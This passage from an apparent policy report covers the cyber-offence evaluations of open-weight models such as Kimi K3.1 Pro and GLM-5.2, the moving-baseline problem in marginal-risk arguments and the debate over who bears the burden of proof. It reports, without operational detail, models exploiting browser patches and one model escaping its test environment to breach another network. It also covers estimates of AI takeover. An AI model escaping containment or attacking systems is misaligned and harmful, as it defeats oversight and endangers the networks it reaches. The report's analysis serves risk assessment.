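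The estimates also depend on when they were made. Epoch published its October estimate a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. Raschka's two figures for that model differ only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag also varies widely between releases: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. These figures for general capability do not show the steady narrowing that UK AISI found for cyber ability.

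All of these methods can understate how long closed developers have had an ability. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

A lag in months also does not measure how far apart models are in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. UK AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

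A low price can partly make up for lower ability. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the main cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, though the DeepSeek model made less progress on average.

### The July 2026 test of Kimi K3

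Kimi K3 gave the first indication of how open-weight models would compare with the closed models of spring 2026. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights.

They used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and scores points for how far it gets towards exploiting it. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

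The agencies also ran K3 on "The Last Ones", the range that UK AISI had used for GLM-5.2. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines the results from NIST with the average US score on ExploitBench from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
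|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was well below the leading US models, but it was the strongest open-weight model the agencies had tested. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out, only a month before K3. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the range on average.

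NIST concluded from the one complete attack that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. But with only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. TechInformed adds that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

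The range was also easier than most real networks. It had a planted attack path and no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off security alerts. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the agencies could run, so their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those for other models.

The agencies switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure their maximum abilities, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The results therefore show that K3 added nothing beyond the abilities of the best closed models. But for an attacker who could not get past those models' safeguards, GLM-5.2 was the better baseline, and K3 was clearly more capable than GLM-5.2.

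### How Moonshot removed cyber data from K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had deliberately weakened the model's hacking ability to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's models got steadily better at exploiting flaws as the company increased post-training, although it had not set out to teach them this. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

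Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these removals. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with each flaw.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyber data removed (released) | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

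The K3 score comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so the released model is still far better than K3 at exploiting flaws.

The removal worked much less well than O'Brien and colleagues' filtering of biological data, perhaps for two reasons. They filtered the data before pretraining, while Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and K3 could already exploit some flaws. Programming and hacking also overlap more than general knowledge and virology do. A model that understands in detail how a program works has much of what it needs to find the program's mistakes, and Moonshot could hardly remove that understanding from a model it sells to programmers.

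The comparison covers the model as Moonshot released it. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could train it on security tasks again and might recover some or all of the lost 9.5 points.

Moonshot's aim is a marginal-risk argument with the closed frontier as its baseline. The company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This commitment is useful because outsiders can test it and it would rule out releasing a model that is better at hacking than any closed one. But it compares the models' capabilities without accounting for how much of those capabilities people can actually use.

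Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same with-and-without comparison. It would show how much of a model's hacking ability comes from data its developer could have left out.

### K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI tested the released model against Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the number of complete attacks:

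| Range | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Small company network with antivirus and other basic protections; the model starts inside it | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Better-protected network; the model starts outside it | 1 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | Well-secured network with no planted route in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, K3.1 Pro's small lead could easily be due to chance. On Doing Life, K3.1 Pro reached step 20 of 23 on average, and Mythos 5 reached step 19. On Doing Life Advanced, Mythos 5 came within two steps of the end in its best attempt. Each of K3.1 Pro's successful runs cost about $42.

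Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out and published the weights less than two weeks later, so the lag stayed within UK AISI's July estimate. But open-weight models had become much better at cyberattacks. In July the best open-weight model matched closed models from before the spring 2026 jumps in ability, and by November an open-weight model matched a closed model from after those jumps.

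By then, closed models had advanced the frontier again. A week earlier, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that these two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network in every completed run. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 managed it once. On this test, K3.1 Pro therefore met Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier.

The comparison is different for an ordinary criminal, because Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public. UK AISI also had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards to test it, whereas it tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, and K3.1 Pro refused no tasks. If the baseline is what an unapproved user can get a closed model to do, K3.1 Pro may add considerable risk. How much it adds depends on how often attackers get past the safeguards of publicly available closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which these tests did not measure.

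The test networks had no human defenders or cloud services, and UK AISI did not test the two models on developing exploits, the skill Moonshot had tried to reduce.

### Whether defenders still have better tools

Kapoor and colleagues' first assumption, about access to tools, is still true of some defenders. Epoch AI recounts that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. The organisations Anthropic chose could use the model before any attacker could download a similar one.

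In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already caught up too much for such limits to matter. The July test of K3 suggests this was premature, because the best closed models were still far ahead. Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber tests, so the organisations with access from April may have had a head start of almost seven months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

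Most defenders had no such head start. A volunteer who maintains a small software library, or a town council with old computers, is unlikely to be an AI company's partner. Open-weight models can help these defenders most. Moonshot argues that such models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A security team can also run the model privately, without sending details of the organisation's weaknesses to an outside company.

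Security teams also have reason to choose open-weight models because they rarely refuse requests. To check whether a flaw is serious, a tester often has to show that someone could exploit it, and a closed model's safeguards may block that request. In a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The lack of refusals makes the model more useful to both testers and attackers. The developer of a closed model could provide much of the same benefit with less danger by verifying security professionals and lifting the restrictions for them.

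Good tools also do not help much if fixes take too long to reach users. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the corrected code is public before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could work backwards from such fixes to exploits. It produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. These exploits let an attacker copy files from a user's computer if the user simply visited a website. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

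Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to benefit from better access to their own systems, but in the Firefox case that advantage disappears as soon as the defender publishes the fix. Attackers can then use a model months behind the frontier, because they can see from the fix where to look.

### Whether the balance has shifted

The assumption that attack and defence will stay in balance now looks weaker, although there is stronger evidence that AI models have become better at cyberattacks than that they have increased harm. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. In October so many critical flaws came to light, including some in the programming platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October".

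Attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw until users install the fix, but disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees much of the wave of new disclosures as a costly effort to repair the internet, and cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks are under strain.

Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He said GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign of new harm. By contrast, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

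After Black October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive disruption. Lambert pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox example, a criminal would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it.

A quiet month is weak evidence in either direction, because attackers may need longer to adopt a new model and victims may not discover an intrusion for some time. GLM-5.3 may also have been less capable than Lambert assumed, since UK AISI names K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges. If so, Lambert's argument has been properly tested only since 4 November.

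Attackers have certainly used AI in real intrusions. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes three cases:

- In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely.
- In July 2026 a model escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's network, in what the consultancy calls the Hugging Face incident.
- By mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country.

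The consultancy does not connect any of these cases with an open-weight model. The cases show that AI can make real attacks worse, but not that publishing weights has done so. But public reports probably undercount attacks that involve open-weight models, because nobody monitors a model running on an attacker's own machines.

The lack of known misuse, which Kapoor and colleagues cited in 2024, also deserves less weight now, because tests have shown that open-weight models can turn software flaws into working attacks.

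### What a short lag means for defenders

Even a short lag behind closed models lowers the marginal risk of an open-weight release. If a closed model has been on sale for four months, some attackers will already have tricked it into helping them, and some defenders will have used it to repair their systems. The open-weight model then adds less risk than it would have on the day the closed one came out. A developer that always stays a few months behind, as Moonshot says it intends to, can therefore keep the marginal risk of each release lower.

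But a shorter lag also gives defenders less time to prepare, as UK AISI notes about its own estimate. If the lag falls from eight months to four, an organisation has half as long to find its weak points before criminals can download a model that will find them too. Even eight months is too short for many organisations. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to install a patch, more than three times the gap between Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro.

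K3.1 Pro worked around antivirus software and broke into networks with basic protections, but it failed against Zero Energy, which security specialists had checked for known weaknesses. An organisation that secures its network to that standard is well protected against today's open-weight models, but probably not for long. GPT-6 Astra can already break into Zero Energy, and Faisal reports that UK AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027.

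## Whether small steps hide a large total risk

Moonshot defended Kimi K3.1 Pro by comparing it with closed models that had been public for months. But it came much closer to automating attacks than GLM-5.2, which had probably been the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks five months earlier.

Both comparisons are legitimate, but a developer has a reason to prefer the first. Once people have downloaded a model, the next developer can count it as part of the baseline. Every release can then pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk grows to a level nobody would have accepted at the start. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this possibility in their gpt-oss study.

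### Ten releases that all pass

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 1.0% a year, and developers release ten open-weight models, one after another, each adding 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. A rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.25 points to the risk at the time of its release.

| Release | Added since the previous release | Added since the start | Yearly risk |
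|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 1.2% |
| Second | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 1.4% |
| Fifth | 0.2 points | 1.0 point | 2.0% |
| Tenth | 0.2 points | 2.0 points | 3.0% |

All ten releases pass, but the yearly risk of an attack triples from 1.0% to 3.0%. At 1.0% a year, the chance of at least one attack in a decade is about 10%, and at 3.0% it is about 26%. The risk reached 3.0% without any developer breaking the rule or anyone deciding that this level was acceptable.

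A rule that limits the percentage increase would be even looser, because the permitted step grows with the risk. If each release may raise the existing risk by a fifth, ten releases could take it from 1.0% to 6.2%.

Small steps are also hard to measure. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success, so a trial of that size would very probably miss an increase of a fifth. A developer that relied on such trials could truthfully report "no significant uplift" ten times in a row. Comparing with the starting point would be more likely to reveal the total increase, because larger effects are easier to detect.

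In the *International AI Safety Report*, the 2026 edition's definition of risk corresponds to the total in this example, and the January 2025 edition's definition of marginal risk corresponds to the step. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) discuss the 2025 edition in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, and warn about the total. They argue that because nobody systematically tracks these abilities in advance, people may notice that models have crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused them.

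### When the increases add up

The example assumes that the risk from each release persists. That is more realistic for open-weight models, which stay in the baseline once released, than for closed models, which their developers can withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and which the company could not have recalled.

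The example also assumes that each model gives attackers something new. If ten models all offer the same help, the first accounts for nearly all the added risk. The objection therefore applies mainly to a series of releases in which each model is more capable, cheaper or easier to misuse than the last.

Finally, the example leaves out improvements in defence. If defenders cut the yearly risk by 0.2 points after every release, it would return to 1.0% each time. Whether they can keep up varies by field. Hospitals, which are slow to install security patches, will probably not keep up with open-weight models that improve every few months.

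A list of approved releases doesn't show the total risk, so an analyst has to measure it separately. The IWF's count of AI-generated child abuse videos, for example, is growing, but nobody can divide that total among particular models.

### How a rival's release can lower OpenAI's safeguards

Some AI companies have written comparisons with their rivals into their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development. Publishing a model's weights can require a new assessment.

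A section called "Marginal risk" deals with the possibility that another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, under four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer did this.
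- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when the framework came out. The conditions do prevent OpenAI from quietly matching a careless rival, but two of them are relative to what the rival has done. When OpenAI judges whether its change would increase the overall risk, that risk already includes the rival's release. The minimum level of protection also depends on the rival, and it may be very low if the rival's model is open-weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, refused none of UK AISI's cyberattack tasks, so almost any working safeguard would be more protective.

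Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions do not apply to this step, so a rival's release could influence a decision without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company announced this in August 2026, after one unreleased model breached Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI found that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach that level.

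OpenAI's response to Astra suggests that a threshold based on what a model can do may slow a company down even when it has strong competitors. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. A page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December lists version 3.4, in effect since July, as the current policy.

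The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic says it will keep its protections against its models helping with known types of chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now. A rival's careless release should not weaken that commitment, but it can give Anthropic a reason to continue without meeting the stricter industry-wide standard, which the company says it cannot follow alone.

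Anthropic has extra duties if it believes that the industry's absolute level of risk is high and defends going ahead partly by pointing to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It must then publish:

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its models available or developing more capable ones;
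- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk assessment. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when one of its models poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

That last promise partly answers the moving-baseline objection, because readers learn about the total risk as well as the risk each step adds. But the duties mostly require Anthropic to explain itself, not to stop. It does promise to delay its most capable models until they are safe enough in two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Neither applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the baseline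 is most likely to rise.

Comparisons can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own at a similar or lower cost.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic's earlier promises were less binding than many people thought, because they included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, accepts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If they do, Anthropic's decision will have changed the baseline it was responding to.

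### Rules with a fixed reference date

A company can keep its baseline fixed by tying it to a year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, does this for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second of three risk tiers if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the "baseline of tools available in 2021". Later open-weight releases don't raise that baseline, so the same help still counts as much.

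The tiers for cyberattacks have no such date. The first includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and the second covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" for small organisations. An open-weight model that anyone can download is arguably a public resource, and it may already have removed some bottlenecks. OpenAI could therefore place the same model in a lower tier in 2027 than it would have in 2025.

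Anthropic uses a fixed date for one threshold. The threshold is whether a model could replace the rare specialists whom a team with only "the best AI models as of 2023" would need to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

The EU's code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to Özcan and colleagues, it recommends core safety measures before release for both open-weight and closed models. Developers find it hard to monitor open-weight models after release, so the code encourages them to focus on earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on their models.

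OpenAI's document for the code applies a limit to each model. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes explicitly deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Such limits can prevent a single very dangerous release, but they do not necessarily control the total risk, because ten models can each pose an acceptable risk and together pose an unacceptable one.

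Outsiders also need to see how a company has applied its rules. Özcan and colleagues criticise Meta for releasing its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one, but without it outsiders could not check what Meta had compared the models with.

Özcan and colleagues want developers to base openness on demonstrated safety, not "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure". Rejecting precedent would rule out the argument that a model is safe to release merely because someone has already released one nearly as dangerous. They also point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. If the baseline moves with each release, the less cautious company's decision makes similar releases easier to defend.

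### What supporters of marginal risk can reply

Supporters can answer that withholding a model adds no safety if an equally dangerous one is already public. Suppose an eleventh developer in the example has a model that helps attackers exactly as much as the tenth developer's. The yearly risk is 3.0% whether or not the eleventh developer publishes its model. Keeping it private would only deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model.

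This reply is sound only if the existing model is in fact public and equal to the new one. A new model with the same test scores may still add risk if it is much cheaper to run. The reply is much weaker when the other release is only a prediction. Suppose two developers have equally capable unreleased models. The first release, whichever it is, would add 1.0 point to the yearly risk, and the second would add nothing more. If each developer expects the other to publish, each can calculate its own marginal risk as zero. If both then publish, the risk rises by 1.0 point, which neither has counted.

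The case for releasing Alpaca had a similar weakness. Others might well have published such a recipe soon anyway, but if every developer relies on that kind of prediction, their own releases can make it come true.

Another reply is that the objection applies only when analysts move the baseline, which the definition of marginal risk does not require. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, so an analyst can follow their framework and still compare a 2026 model with the tools of 2021.

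That is a good defence of the 2024 paper but only a partial defence of developers who cite marginal risk. The framework requires analysts to state their baseline, so readers can notice a convenient choice, but analysts can still make one. Moonshot, for example, says it aims to stay behind the most advanced closed models, which allows its models to become more dangerous for as long as closed models do.

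Supporters can also point out that the total risk is a poor guide to a single decision. Suppose the yearly risk is 3.0% and a new model would help defenders enough to lower it to 2.9%. A regulator that looked only at the total might block the model because the world was already too dangerous, and so keep the risk at 3.0%. The regulator needs to know the marginal risk to see that this release would help.

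### Testing three repairs on the example

The table applies four rules to the same ten releases. For the last rule, suppose that each release has a 50% chance of leading another developer to publish a model that adds 0.2 points. The expected increase is then 0.3 points per release.

| Rule | Releases that pass | Final yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 0.25 points above the current risk | 10 | 3.0% |
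| No more than 0.25 points above the risk at the start | 1 | 1.2% |
| Total risk of no more than 2.0% | 5 | 2.0% |
| No more than 0.25 points, including the expected effect on other developers | 0 | 1.0% |

**A fixed reference date** stops the drift, and companies already use one. Its main weakness is that it becomes less informative with time. Almost any capable model in 2026 offers more help than the tools of 2021, so the comparison may produce the same warning for a model that adds a new danger and one that duplicates what people have already downloaded. Experiments also become harder to run, because recreating the conditions of 2021 would mean keeping one group of participants away from AI, including the AI-written answers in search engines.

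A developer can avoid much of this problem by reporting two comparisons, one with the best models already available and one with a baseline from a fixed date. The first shows what the release would change, and the second shows how much the total risk has changed since that date. This takes little extra work when testers keep using the same test. For instance, UK AISI ran both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, so anyone can see how much further the newer model got.

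**A cap on total risk** addresses the objection most directly, but it is the hardest repair to carry out. Nobody can measure the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack to within a fraction of a percentage point. Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide who may use the remaining allowance. In the example, the first five developers use all of it, which would reward haste and could exclude a sixth model with much greater benefits. If closed models alone pushed the risk to 2.0%, the cap would block every open-weight release that added any risk.

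A single company cannot enforce a cap on its competitors. Anthropic suggests that third parties should oversee all relevant frontier developers and that countries should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. A cap would need at least that much cooperation. It would also have to take effect before total risk reached the limit, because regulators could not reduce that risk by withdrawing open-weight models.

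In a less ambitious version, developers or governments could review all recent releases together at regular intervals and require stronger evidence for new ones if the total risk had grown too much. Anthropic already does something similar for its own models, publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers all the models it offers to the public. But one company's report cannot capture the combined effect of ten developers, so a government body or an independent group would have to do the wider review.

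**Counting the effect on other developers** corrects an omission in the usual calculation. A release can lead to others in at least three ways. Developers can build on the weights, as Stanford did with Qwen for s1, train their own models on the released model's output, or cite the release as a reason to relax their own safeguards, which OpenAI's framework explicitly allows under four conditions. In the example, including these effects changes the ten approvals to refusals.

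The result depends on the 50% figure, which a real developer could only guess. At 25%, the expected increase would be exactly 0.25 points and every release would pass. A well-protected model might also reduce risk by attracting users who would otherwise have chosen a more dangerous one, and Anthropic argues that responsible developers need to keep up with the frontier to do safety research and advance the public benefit. A developer that counts such benefits should also count the releases it may provoke, and state its estimates of both so that others can challenge them.

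## Who must prove their case when a release cannot be undone

A developer that tries to count the releases it may provoke has to guess most of the numbers. Good evidence is also lacking on many other questions about open-weight models, so the decision to release often depends on who has to supply it. In an uncertain case, the weights stay private if developers must show that the model is safe, but are published online if critics must show that it is dangerous. The marginal-risk framework does not settle who must supply the evidence, because it is a method for estimating risk, not for determining whether a developer should release a model.

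### Why advocates of restriction put the burden on developers

Seger and colleagues think wrongly publishing a model is a worse mistake than wrongly withholding it, because a company that was too cautious can still publish later, but a release cannot be undone.

Their 2023 report was mainly about models that did not exist yet, which helps explain why the 2024 marginal-risk paper found so little evidence in it. They say in a footnote that they do not claim existing models are too risky and make no prediction about the next generation. They argue that it is prudent to assume the next generation could be dangerous, because developers have often discovered what a model can do only after deploying it.

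They cite a 2023 warning from Anthropic that within two to three years, models without safeguards could help people misuse biology. Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 fit that forecast, but a laboratory trial with novices that year did not confirm it.

Rare catastrophes also provide little data. Özcan and colleagues write that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". If open-weight models had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 66% chance of four years in a row without one. The lack of a catastrophe since LLaMA leaked in 2023 is therefore compatible with a serious risk, and people had much weaker models for most of that time. However, it doesn't show that the risk is high either, and the same uncertainty would apply to almost any powerful new technology.

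### How much openness they would still accept

Seger and colleagues say that openness has brought substantial net benefits so far. They recommend withholding a model's weights, "at least initially", only if the developer finds significant threats that the benefits do not outweigh. Better defences may later make release safe. In the meantime, the developer could give researchers and auditors special access or release the model in stages. They also want testers to fine-tune a model before release to see what others could turn it into. When the stakes are high, they want governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines.

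They also avoid defining dangerous models as those at the frontier. A model can be too dangerous to publish even if better closed ones exist, so Moonshot's aim of staying behind the closed frontier would not be enough for them.

Özcan and colleagues place the burden on developers more firmly. They want a company to open a model only when there is credible evidence that it can effectively reduce the risks. Their proposal has several tiers:

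| Kind of model | Recommended access |
|---|---|
| Low-risk models, which may include most models today | Open weights |
| Frontier models above a safety threshold that offer clear scientific benefits | Downloads for verified researchers, or use in a sandbox that does not expose the weights |
| Models that nobody can release safely | No release, at least until safeguards improve |

Verified access would work like UK Biobank, which shares medical data with approved researchers. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA, and the weights soon leaked. A sandbox avoids that danger because researchers never receive the weights, but it limits what they can study.

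The proposal still needs thresholds, which its authors want government AI safety institutes to develop. Without them, developers can't reliably tell which tier a model belongs in. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI tested a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

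### Why safeguards can't yet carry the burden

A developer could meet a demand for proof more easily if its model's safeguards survived fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues, who include Elizabeth Seger and several people who also wrote the 2024 marginal-risk paper, list 16 unsolved technical problems in this area. Filtering the training data resists fine-tuning better than adding safeguards later, but even a fine-tuning attack lasting thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

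Few developers report trying to solve these problems. Casper's team examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing what people could do by tampering with its model, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Some may have done such work without reporting it. Casper writes in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that a search of Hugging Face turns up about 7,000 models that people have modified to remove their safeguards.

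To prove that a model is safe, a developer currently has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the ability adds little to what people already have. The model's refusals are rarely enough proof.

Casper and colleagues favour a balance of open-weight and closed models, and say it is unclear how much risk the open ones add. They write that publishing the weights of some models might enable severe misuse, while keeping others closed might hinder science or concentrate power.

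### Greenblatt's comparison of deaths and safety research

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects some open releases to kill many people but advises against campaigning to stop them. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he estimates that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than offering them only as well-protected closed models. This is an average over possible years, most with few deaths and a few with enormous numbers.

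Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires a larger increase or deadlier attacks. He calls the estimate very uncertain, partly because it depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

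At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the economic benefits of open weights are that large, and would consider release harmful if misuse were the only danger.

But he worries more about AI systems taking control from humans, which he gives a roughly 30% chance. He expects takeover and other AI dangers to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights let researchers outside AI companies examine and retrain capable models, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these effects probably save more lives than misuse would take.

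This argument depends heavily on the size of the takeover estimate. Twenty percent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so open release would make up for a year of misuse deaths if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. Someone who expected a thousandth as many takeover deaths would need open release to reduce them by about 6%, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt does not calculate how much open weights help safety research.

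His recommendations are more cautious than his conclusion might suggest:

- He does not advocate releasing these models, and considers release an aggressive act by a company unless an impartial and legitimate body made the decision.
- He advises people who worry most about takeover not to oppose release at this level, partly because the fight would be politically costly.
- He wants developers to test for biological risk, filter virology out of the training data and support stricter screening of DNA orders.
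- He thinks release will probably become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or copy themselves and survive without human help.

He also says the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Seger and colleagues recommend that kind of access as an alternative to release.

### Why opponents want proof of danger

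In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Brooks (2025) puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Brooks is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and formerly led public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. He says the evidence should meet "a minimum threshold of confidence" but does not say how high that should be.

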